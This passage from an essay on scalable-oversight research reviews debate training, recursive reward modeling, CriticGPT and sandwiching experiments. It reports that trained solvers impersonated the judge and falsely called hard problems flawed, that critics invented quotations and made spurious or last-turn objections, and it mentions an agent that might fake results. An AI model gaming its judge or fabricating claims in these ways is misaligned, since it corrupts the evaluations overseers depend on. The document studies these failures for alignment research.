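| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.74% |
| Answer key | 77.30% |

The judge's mistakes lowered the solver's peak score by 4.67 points (77.30 − 72.63). Debate recovered 2.11 of those points (74.74 − 72.63), or about 45%. Because the gap is small, a debate peak just one point lower would have reduced the recovery to 24%. The answer-key figure (77.30) also comes from a single training run. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

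The trend after the peak matters more than the two-point gain. As training continued, accuracy declined with the judge alone but levelled off with debate. The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge who is always right and 0 for one who does no better than chance. It penalises indiscriminate approval. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves those 75 and 20 of the 25 wrong ones is right 80% of the time but scores only about 0.40. The coefficient fell steadily with the judge alone and stayed stable for much longer with debate.

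Developers without an answer key cannot tell when performance peaks. If they train with the judge alone and stop too late, the model could spend much of its training getting worse. Stopping late does little harm with debate, as long as the plateau lasts.

The transcripts show some of the behavior that debate prevented. Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. It also claimed that difficult problems were flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not impersonate the judge or the critic, but it still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

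Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, and the solver hacked it faster. Adding a critique slowed the hacking, and letting the solver reply to the critique slowed it further. With both the critique and the reply, the solver trained by the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained by the normal judge with a critique alone. This is some evidence that later turns can help during training, even though Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals with finished models.

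Even the normal judge had a harder task than the judge in the theory, because it ruled on the final answer rather than the reasoning. If the critic exposes a bad step, the answer may still be right, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out.

### Critics that learn to fool the judge

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because a critic that concedes and loses all eight verdicts gets no reward, while one that wins a single verdict with a petty objection gets 0.125. Critics learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but also to quibble about wording, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones. With the weakened judge, they invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

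Kenton and colleagues accept some dishonesty from the critic because developers discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. A solution that survives such attacks should be sound. But they were disappointed that the critic used capital letters and demanded that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw.

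In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking probably results from debate training by default, unless developers restrict the players. Their word limits prevented the collapse, but such limits can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. A critic of the irrigation plan might mention seawater in 100 words, but would have little room for the well readings and the geology that make the warning credible.

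The solver can improve even when the critic learns to hack the judge. In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on competition mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to make spurious objections that the judge accepted. In a longer version of the game, the critic first agreed with a solution, then objected to it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

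Accuracy can rise in these conditions because the solver learns from differences in reward. Suppose the judge at first approves 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks reduce these figures to 30% and 5%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but they still earn six times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so the solver still benefits from being correct. If the critic wins every debate, correct and wrong solutions both earn nothing, and the solver has no reason to prefer correct ones. This may be why accuracy rose in one project and collapsed in the unrestricted runs of the other.

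*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that wrongly approving an answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while wrongly rejecting one only withholds a reward. A critic that hacks the judge mostly causes wrongful rejections.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve before training, and the judging had little room to improve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team weakened the model by shortening its private reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' own model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. On this account, a model that has little mathematics left to learn improves mainly at persuasion. The explanation is plausible, but the two projects also used different models, training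 methods and rules, and neither varied difficulty alone. The word limit may account for part of the difference, since Kenton and colleagues' own critic came to dominate when they removed it.

They also tested whether the critic could be more useful if its reward depended on the truth. They froze the solver and used the answer key to train the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Identifying the correct verdict was apparently easier than convincing this judge of it, which is a bad sign for truth advantage. Changing the rules to match a theorem may not be enough either. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, studied misaligned incentives in agents trained on prover-estimator debate with rewards designed to fit the theory's assumptions.

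### Does the critic need training?

In 2026, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, tried a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, they had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals of every critique. They then calculated what would happen if each side drew several of its options at random and used the one the judge scored highest. This imitates some of the pressure of training without changing the model, though generating about 50,000 texts cost about $500 per question.

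The Arcadia Alignment team used 28 questions about programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. In programming, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy, and adding an ordinary critic removed this effect. But using the best of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the tasks. The team regard it as unresolved whether a stronger critic improves accuracy, because their method is too noisy to detect small gains and their questions may have been too easy for a stronger critic to matter.

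Better critiques did help on five of the ten programming questions, where they were more likely to include a specific input on which the program fails. One program was meant to calculate how many random steps a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a network. After an ordinary critique that included no failing case, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. According to a stronger critique, the program gives 6 for three points in a row with the walker starting in the middle, when the answer should be 4. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The program was wrong, but the judge reached that verdict after reading a faulty calculation. The correct answer is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach one end and an average of four more to reach the other.

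Kenton and colleagues' preliminary results suggest, contrary to Arcadia Alignment's, that the critic needs training. When the critic did not train alongside the solver, the solver did no better than with no critic, and sometimes worse. One possible reason for the difference is that Arcadia Alignment's method treats every question separately, so it cannot produce a habit that works on all of them, such as impersonating the judge. A fixed critic may cope with the best of ten solutions but fail against a solver that has had thousands of chances to learn what the critic overlooks.

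### Judge hacking without an answer key

Without an answer key, developers would see only the reward, which can rise for two different reasons. Suppose they train a model to write irrigation plans, and its average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.80.

| | Plans that are safe | Safe plans approved | Harmful plans approved | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 90% | 15% | 0.60 |
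| After training, if the plans improved | 87% | 90% | 15% | 0.80 |
| After training, if the model hacked the judge | 60% | 90% | 65% | 0.80 |

Developers could tell the last two rows apart in an afternoon for mathematics, but for irrigation plans they would have to wait until the wells turned salty.

An answer key also helps researchers design the game. Kenton and colleagues did not use theirs to reward the solver in their debates, but with it they found that accuracy collapsed when critiques could be any length, and that asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking. Developers working on irrigation plans would have no answer key, so they would have to borrow a word limit that suited mathematics without knowing whether it also suited their problem.

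Some hacking can be detected without an answer key. Anyone who reads the transcripts will notice a solver pretending to be the judge, and Kenton and colleagues expect people to audit debates even when AI models judge them. For tasks with no clear right answer, they suggest using a more powerful model as a stand-in for the truth. Either check could catch a crude trick. But a more powerful model cannot observe the tenth year either, and if it also treats a few years of stable readings as proof that the wells are safe, it will approve the same bad plans.

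Developers could also test the trained model on other questions with known answers. One of Kenton and colleagues' experiments suggests that this would catch some hacks. They trained on only a fifth of the problems and found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics did. They suggest that this is because a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while each problem needs its own mathematics. A model that learned to impersonate the judge while writing irrigation plans would therefore probably do so in a mathematics test too. But a trick that works only on forecasts might never show up in such a test. For example, a model could learn that the judge trusts any plan that gives a precise probability of salt in the tenth year, even if the number has no basis.

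## Recursive reward modeling and experiments with AI-assisted evaluators

A critic trained in a debate earns reward when the judge sides with it, and some critics learned to quibble or invent quotations. In recursive reward modeling, developers train assistants on people's ratings of how useful their help was, not on whether they beat an opponent. An assistant can still earn higher ratings by looking more useful than it is, so the scheme depends on people being able to tell good help from bad.

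### The induction argument

Leike and colleagues compare the case for their scheme to mathematical induction, a way of proving that a statement holds for every whole number. A mathematician proves it for the first number, then proves that whenever it holds for one number it also holds for the next. For recursive reward modeling, the two parts are:

1. A person can evaluate A(1)'s work without help, so training on that person's ratings produces an A(1) that does what the person intends.
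2. If A(*k*−1) does what the person intends, its help lets the person evaluate A(*k*) accurately, so training produces an A(*k*) that also does what the person intends.

In the fantasy-novel example, a person can check A(1)'s chapter summaries by reading the chapters, then use such summaries to rate the novels that A(2) writes. Leike and colleagues point out that most educated people could do the assistant's job, though few could write the novel. Similarly, peer reviewers routinely assess research results that took far more effort to produce than to review.

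The second part of the argument assumes that evaluation is easier than production at every level. Leike and colleagues note that this fails for yes-or-no questions, because someone who can tell whether "yes" is right can already answer the question. They think the assumption holds if the system also has to explain its answer, because checking an explanation is usually easier than finding one. That is true of a mathematical proof, but less clearly true of an explanation of why the coastal wells will stay fresh for ten years, because that explanation is partly a forecast.

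Leike and colleagues compare a long chain to a company in which every manager evaluates only their direct reports. If everyone is competent, the company can do work that no single employee could evaluate. The comparison also suggests how the scheme could fail. If a junior engineer leaves a problem out of the first report, a chief executive who reads only summaries from below will not learn of it, even if every manager in between is honest.

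### How errors accumulate

Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate along the chain. If they do, a loss of accuracy that would be hard to notice in any one assistant can make a long chain unreliable. For example, if each level keeps 95% of the accuracy of the level below, about 60% of the original accuracy (0.95¹⁰) is left after ten levels. If each level keeps 99%, about 90% is left.

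The calculation assumes that no level ever repairs a mistake it inherits. Leike and colleagues propose correcting such mistakes by using several assistants instead of one, or by training assistants to look for earlier mistakes and counteract them. Suppose each level adds errors in 5% of cases but also removes half of the errors it inherits. The error rate is then 5% at the first level, 7.5% at the second and 8.75% at the third, and it never exceeds 10%. However, several assistants built on the same model may all make the same mistake, and an assistant can only counteract a mistake it recognises.

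Developers could also use fewer levels, but each assistant would then have to help evaluate a much stronger system. Joshua Engels and colleagues studied this kind of chain in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), using four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a wargame. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate had the highest success rate for the same skill gap, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

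The Elo ratings used for debaters can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a person has to oversee a system rated 400 points higher through a chain of independent steps, and the rules of the game give the overseer at each step an advantage worth 300 points. Oversight succeeds only if the overseer wins at every step.

| Steps in the chain | Gap at each step | Overseer wins a step | Whole chain holds |
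|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 200 points | 64% | 41% |
| 4 | 100 points | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 50 points | 81% | 18% |

One intermediate assistant helps a little, but using more than one lowers the chance of success. Without the 300-point advantage, a direct attempt would succeed 9% of the time and a chain of four steps less than 2% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show that adding assistants can't replace a method that favours the overseer at each step, which the induction argument assumes exists.

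### Dividing up the evaluation of a released gene

Leike and colleagues give the example of a new gene in an ecosystem but do not work it out. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a plan to release insects carrying a gene that reduces the fertility of a crop pest. The official rating the plan could divide the evaluation among assistants. Each assistant needs training, so someone must be able to tell when it has done its job well.

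| Assistant's job | How a person could rate the work | When |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise published studies of similar genes | Compare the summary with the studies | Now |
| Check the code of a population model | Run the code on cases with known results | Now |
| List the known predators of the pest | Compare the list with field surveys | Now |
| Predict how the gene spreads in caged insects | Run the cage experiment | Within months |
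| Predict which wild species will decline in ten years | Wait for the result | After the release |
| Name the effects that the other jobs leave out | Compare with a complete list, which nobody has | Perhaps never |
| Say how the ecosystem would have fared without the gene | Nothing to compare it with | Never |

The first four assistants could be very useful. Officials approve releases without having read every relevant study, and a reliable summary could alert them to a danger that some biologist has already described. The last three jobs determine whether the plan is safe in the long run. If developers train assistants for them anyway, the ratings will reward predictions that sound plausible to the official, and developers will face the original difficulty again in training the assistants.

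The division also has to leave nothing out, so Leike and colleagues would give the sixth job in the table to an AI critic. People can recognise some omissions once somebody names them. An official who reads "nobody has asked what eats the pest's larvae" will probably see that the question is relevant. But a person can only rate the suggestions the critic makes, so a critic that never mentions the soil fungi isn't penalised for the omission.

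Leike and colleagues also propose collecting feedback on outcomes that have not happened, for example by describing them to people. An AI system could then learn, before any fish is lost, that people would regret losing a native fish, but people can't say whether this release would lead to that loss.

Dividing a question into parts does not always lead to simpler questions. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) sketches how to divide the task of writing a report on climate change. One part is to list promising measures, which leads to smaller questions such as how effective it is to reduce food waste. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) uses the same subject to show how division can become circular. A question about how to solve climate change may lead to difficult economic questions,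 and answering those may require predictions about the effects of climate change. Both papers came from OpenAI, and both tested AI assistance on tasks where the division does end.

### Summaries of books that the evaluators had not read

Wu and colleagues built the closest thing to a full recursive chain. They wanted a model that could summarise entire novels, which is a slow task to evaluate. A person needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it. The team therefore divided the job as follows:

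1. A program cuts the book into passages of a few hundred words, about 200 for an average book.
2. A version of GPT-3 summarises each passage.
3. The same model summarises groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries.
4. It continues in this way, usually for two more rounds, until one summary covers the whole book.

People wrote example summaries at each level and compared pairs of summaries from the model. The team trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to improve the model's summaries. These tasks didn't require anyone to read a whole book, and summarizing one by hand took over 50 times as long as a single task.

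For the final test, Wu and colleagues used Goodreads' 40 most popular books published in 2020, books the model could not have seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15% got a 5. The human summaries sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

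Whole-book summaries were rated lower than the separate tasks at any level, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from lower levels to higher ones. Training on all levels was also no better than training only on the first few passages of each book and the first summary that combined them, and the last model they trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. They do not know exactly why, so the experiment does not show how quickly accuracy falls from level to level, but it does show that the loss is large enough to matter with four levels.

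Their examples show how dividing the text causes mistakes. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A person who checks the original can correct this sort of error. Information that no summary mentions is harder to recover. In a mystery, a detail may look unimportant until the last chapter. A novel may also show resentment growing through many small incidents, each too slight for a chapter summary, so the book summary misses one of the main themes.

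Many delayed harms look small in their early years. Suppose the salt in a coastal well rises by 3% a year. An assistant that summarises one year of records would reasonably write "little change". After 20 years the well is 80% saltier, but an official who reads the 20 yearly summaries sees "little change" in each one. An assistant that read each well's records across all the years would easily find the trend. But someone has to think of dividing the records by well instead of by year, and Wu and colleagues used a fixed rule that split every book into consecutive sections.

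The training could not have taught the model to keep such details. People rated each summary only against the text that the model had summarised, which at the higher levels meant other summaries. A summary that faithfully repeated a mistake from a lower level could therefore get full marks. Wu and colleagues also rewarded each summary separately, so the model got no reward for keeping a clue from chapter 2 that explains chapter 30. They would have preferred to let people consult the book whenever the summaries seemed confusing or contradictory, and thought this might have reduced the accumulation of errors. They did not do so because their models could read only short texts and because the simpler method made the job easier. In Leike and colleagues' scheme, by contrast, the assistants help a person evaluate the real result, but the result of a ten-year plan does not yet exist when the person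 has to judge the plan.

### Critics that help people find flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues tested a single level of assistance. They trained a language model to write summaries and criticise them, and asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of fairly long texts. People worked alone half of the time, and the rest of the time they also saw eight criticisms written by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

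With help, people found about 50% more flaws. For summaries written by the model, the share they criticised rose from 54% when they worked alone to 78% with help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. People who see a list of complaints may agree with some that are wrong, so we can't conclude from these numbers alone that the evaluations improved.

The team checked this with summaries that people had written to mislead. Each writer hid a flaw, recorded what it was, and later judged whether the evaluators had found it. Evaluators found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the help had little effect on the share of valid criticisms. This is good evidence that a critic can point people to a real flaw they would otherwise miss. Even with help, though,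 evaluators missed more than half of the planted flaws in a task that took at most ten minutes and let them read the source text.

A critic model also has to describe the flaws it detects. Saunders and colleagues tested whether models do this by having a model produce two answers and picking the better one by two methods. The first used the model's own estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. The second used the criticisms the model wrote, with people judging how serious those were. If the first method picks better answers, the model has some information about quality that its criticisms leave out.

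This was the case for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle. The written criticisms worked better on addition problems and a reading test. For summaries, the difference did not shrink as the models got larger. Saunders and colleagues conclude that larger models may still have relevant knowledge that they do not express as criticism. They also mention a less worrying possibility, that a model can guess which summaries are poor from the writing style without finding a flaw. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either would be a problem for judging the irrigation plan. A model may give the plan a low score because it resembles plans that failed, and the official would still have no reason to give for rejecting it.

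Saunders and colleagues trained their models only to imitate human critics, rather than rewarding them for criticisms that people liked. They point out that a model trained this way is unlikely to make a criticism that none of their evaluators could have written. The evaluators were in effect getting help from a critic that had about the same ability as they did but did not tire.

### CriticGPT and the trouble with invented flaws

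Two years later, OpenAI tried the same idea on work its contractors were already doing. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. The main difficulty was determining which criticisms deserved a reward, because a contractor may be unable to tell whether an obscure criticism is right and may not notice what the critic has missed.

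McAleese and colleagues solved this by having contractors insert bugs into the code. A contractor added a subtle bug to an answer, described it, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked several criticisms of the altered code. Knowing where the bug was made it much easier to tell which criticisms identified it. They trained a reward model on the rankings and trained CriticGPT to score well on it. Critics trained only on ordinary answers, without the inserted bugs, were much worse.

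CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. When the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, other contractors preferred the AI-written critique to the human one 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues add that better programmers could surely have beaten the models, and that the contractors sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

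The critics also invented bugs much more often than people did. A critic that makes more claims finds more of the real bugs, but it also makes more false or petty complaints. McAleese and colleagues could shift this balance in either direction by rewarding longer or shorter criticisms, but they did not know which balance would be best for training.

Teams of contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and less often added their own, so their main contribution was to remove false alarms. They could do this because they could run the code. An official who reads that the pumping plan will dry out a marsh in eight years has no comparable way to check the claim.

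McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had already rated as flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the criticism, and 24% of the time agreed that it contained a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second contractors re-rated answers that had been rated flawless without seeing any criticism, they gave a similarly poor rating 6% of the time.

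The two percentages suggest that the critic found real problems that the first contractor had missed. But the comparison is not clean, because the 24% comes only from answers the critic had picked out, while the 6% comes from flawless answers in general. The second contractors also knew what the critic had said, and nobody had planted the problems, so no record showed whether they were right to agree. In the other 76% of cases, the critic's objection did not lead to a much lower rating, so an evaluator who always believed the critic would have marked down about three good answers for every bad one.

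For delayed harms, the most useful part of this work may be planting flaws. Hydrologists could take a sound irrigation plan, remove a layer of clay from its map of the ground or double its rainfall estimate, and train a critic to find the change, without waiting ten years to see the plan's effects. But the critic would learn to find the kinds of mistakes that hydrologists think of planting, which may differ from those in real plans. McAleese and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their inserted bugs differed from the ones ChatGPT made naturally, and they note that real bugs can be spread over many lines and be hard to locate or explain.

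They also did not train ChatGPT on the assisted ratings, as recursive reward modeling would require, because it would have cost too much. Instead, they assumed that better evaluations would lead to better models. They note that this assumption could fail because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and if it makes the same mistake every time, the trained model can learn to exploit it. Debate experiments have since shown how readily this happens. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing in advance whether a critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, which requires a set of answers already known to be right or wrong.

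### Sandwiching

To test AI assistance on hard questions, researchers need someone who knows the answers. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra described a way to arrange this. Experimenters choose a subject in which an AI system knows more than its users but less than experts. The non-experts try to get good answers with the system's help, and the experts check how well they did. This is called sandwiching because the system's ability lies between that of the two groups.

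Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an influential early test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People chatted with a language model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Others were about stories from the QuALITY dataset, which people couldn't read in the five minutes they had. On both sets, people using the model did better than either people or the model alone. Participants reported cross-examining the model and asking it for specific information, the kind of oversight the researchers hoped to see.

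In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues went back to the records of those conversations. On exam questions, longer conversations tended to end in worse answers, the opposite of what we would expect if questioning the model helped. In 399 attempts, people who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, and people who answered incorrectly had exchanged 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. They found no such pattern for the stories.

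They suggest a simpler explanation for some of the success on the exam questions. People may have answered when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they did not. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100 and guesses the rest from four options. Alone, this person gets 55 right on average, while the model gets 70. If the person answers the 40 familiar questions and copies the model on the other 60, where it is also right 70% of the time, they get 40 + 42 = 82. Together they outscore both the person alone and the model alone, even though the person caught none of the model's 18 mistakes on the unfamiliar questions.

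This strategy stops being useful as models improve, because the person knows less and less that the model does not. It also fails when the model is wrong about something the person has never studied. The reanalysis does not prove that people used this strategy. They probably asked more about the questions they found hardest, which would have had more wrong answers anyway. But the earlier result no longer shows that people can supervise a model by questioning it, because copying could have produced much of the gain.

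Sandwiching also needs experts whose answers are right. For the wells in the tenth year, hydrologists would do better than the district's official, but nobody could use their opinion as an answer key.

### When checking makes people more confident in wrong answers

In the first of Recchia and colleagues' own experiments, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions and could chat with an older model, GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. A second group also read arguments that the model had written for both options and was right 73% of the time, so neither group did better than the model alone.

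For the main experiment, they recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave them much more time. Each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and Lojban, a constructed language. For every question, participants took these steps:

1. They said how likely they thought each of the two answers was.
2. They read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always. Half of the participants also read a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.
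3. They gave their probabilities again.
4. They did about 20 minutes of research online, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities.

GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants with the research questions were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The research questions seemed to do some harm in the first of two groups of recruits, but not in the second.

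The results were more troubling for questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Participants moved towards its answer when they read it, and after 20 minutes of research they had, on average, moved further towards it, even though the research was meant to help them find such errors. This further shift was smaller than when GPT-4 was right, so the research was not useless.

Participants' notes suggest how this happened. Many looked for something that contradicted GPT-4, found nothing, and took this as support. One wrote that no information specifically disputed the AI's answer, and that the only possible conclusion was that it was correct. GPT-4 also suggested what to research, including for the 12 questions it had answered wrongly. Experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions for those 12 were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

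The authors say that their results reveal little about the promise of assisted evaluation in general. They tested simple kinds of help on two-option questions with non-experts, and they did not test multi-turn debates. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a newer model might suggest much better questions. They still ask other researchers to compare every method with simply accepting the model's answer. When they wrote, they knew of no published test with human judges in which a method had beaten a leading model that was free to choose its own answer.

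Earlier research on people working with AI gives some reason to expect this. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better. The experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, did not show the overall disadvantage. But recursive reward modeling is meant for tasks at which the AI is better, where the combination did poorly.

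The participants in the main experiment could have found the truth, because statutes, surgical textbooks and a Lojban grammar already existed. But an official who spends 20 minutes looking for evidence that the new pumping plan has ruined the wells will find none, because the pumping hasn't started. Reports from other coasts may exist, and an assistant that brought them up would help a good deal. If the assistant doesn't mention them, the official is likely to end the search more confident in the plan than before.

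## Whether an opponent will find a harm nobody was looking for

In recursive reward modeling, nobody penalises an assistant for a danger it never mentions. Debate rewards an opponent for a convincing warning, but only an opponent that knows of the danger can give one. If neither the official nor the debaters have thought of seawater, a warning will reach the judge and change the verdict only under four conditions:

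1. The opponent is able to discover the harm.
2. Searching for it pays better than other uses of the opponent's effort.
3. Reporting it pays better than staying silent.
4. The judge believes the report.

The experiments with hidden stories mostly test what the judge believes, because both debaters can read the decisive passage. They provide little evidence about whether a debater would look for a harm that no passage describes.

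### When searching pays

Suppose a critic reviewing the irrigation plan has time to prepare one objection. If it looks for a long-term harm that nobody has suggested, it has a 2% chance of finding one and then a 50% chance that the judge will credit it, so it wins 1% of debates (0.02 × 0.50). If it makes a routine objection, such as that the budget leaves out maintenance, it wins 30%. Training on the judge's verdicts will teach the critic to object about maintenance, even though salt in the wells would harm the district far more.

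Searching looks slightly better if the critic can fall back on the routine objection when it finds nothing, because it then wins 30.4% of debates (0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.30) instead of 30%. But the gain disappears if the time spent searching lowers the routine objection's win rate below about 29.6%. In this example, a critic that has already found the harm still has an incentive to report it, since it wins 50% of the time with the harm and 30% with the routine objection.

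Routine objections might eventually stop working. After enough training, every plan might include a maintenance budget, and the routine objection about maintenance might win only 0.5% of debates. A critic with time for one objection would then do better to search for a harm nobody was looking for. However, critics may never run out of routine objections. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained kept quibbling, and they won almost every debate when they could write at any length.

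The judge could also reward severity. In the standard game, a win is worth the same whether the critic exposed a missing budget line or a ruined aquifer. If winning with a serious harm earned 40 points and winning with a routine objection earned 1, searching for serious harms would earn an average of 0.4 points and raising a routine objection 0.3. But the same rule rewards false alarms. If the judge believes 2% of invented disasters, inventing one earns an average of 0.8 points, twice as much as an honest search. With these numbers, an honest search earns more only if the judge believes fewer than 1% of invented disasters.

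### When both plans have the same flaw

In the original game, each debater defends an answer. Suppose Alice and Bob each propose 12 new wells, at slightly different sites above the same groundwater. If Bob warns the official about seawater, both plans look worse and he gets no advantage over Alice. He would do better to criticise the price of her pumps. He has a reason to raise the seawater problem only if it would hurt her plan more than his.

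This difficulty doesn't arise in the vacation debate, because the passport objection rules out Bali but not Alice's own answer, Alaska. If she had answered Fiji, the objection would have ruled out both answers, and she would have had a reason not to raise it.

One remedy is to use a critic with no plan of its own, as Kenton and colleagues did. Another is for Bob to answer "drill no new wells", which the rules allow. The seawater is then his best argument, provided he knew about it when he chose his answer.

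### Blind spots that models share

Self-play makes discovery harder, because both debaters are copies of one model and have the same gaps in their knowledge. If the model doesn't connect pumping with seawater, its copy probably won't either. Extra critics help only if they overlook different things. If ten critics each have an independent 2% chance of finding the harm, at least one will find it about 18% of the time. If all ten overlook it in the same cases, they will find it only 2% of the time.

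Using critics from different developers would not fully solve this, because their mistakes are also correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

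Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend in 130 models. They compared models of similar accuracy from different developers and found that mistakes overlapped more among the more capable ones. Their measure removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on about 81% of questions if they were unrelated, because both would be right on that many. If they actually agree on 90.5%, the measure is roughly (0.905 − 0.81) ÷ (1 − 0.81) = 0.5, where 0 means no more agreement than between unrelated models and 1 means complete agreement.

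They also found that AI judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51%, against 41% for the smaller Qwen model). A judge that resembles the debaters may therefore be poor at catching the mistakes it shares with them.

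This is indirect evidence about unforeseen harms. Two models that choose the same wrong option won't necessarily overlook the same danger, and an error in the answer key could make two good models appear to share a mistake. Goel and colleagues also did not test debate. Still, the two studies are a good reason not to count a critic from another company as independent.

### Why self-play might still find the harm

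Irving and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect that once training converges, both debaters will try to uncover details and counterarguments the other has missed. Self-play also makes the task harder as the debaters improve. One debater, Alice, at first only has to beat a weak opponent, Bob, but as she improves, Bob has to find something new to beat her.

In the irrigation example, routine objections lose their value as planners learn to answer them, so the critic's best chance of winning becomes an objection that planners have not yet learned to answer. Practice could also raise the 2% chance of finding a harm. A critic that wins once by asking where the water will come from can ask the same question about every later plan. The planner then has to answer it in advance, which improves the final plans even if nobody debates them.

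I find this a convincing reason to expect trained critics to search more widely than untrained ones.

Self-play in debate rewards any overlooked objection that the judge accepts, whether or not it is true. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. In debate, a surprising warning about harm in the tenth year can win because it is right or because the judge is easily alarmed.

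### A safety case built on debate

Self-play helps only if training reaches the state that Irving and colleagues describe. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what developers would have to show before relying on it. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a given purpose.

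Their example is an AI agent that does research for an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. Staff then reset the data centre. The company trains the agent through debate and has to defend four claims:

1. Training has come close to an equilibrium, where neither debater could earn noticeably more by playing differently.
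2. At such an equilibrium, the agent's answers are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

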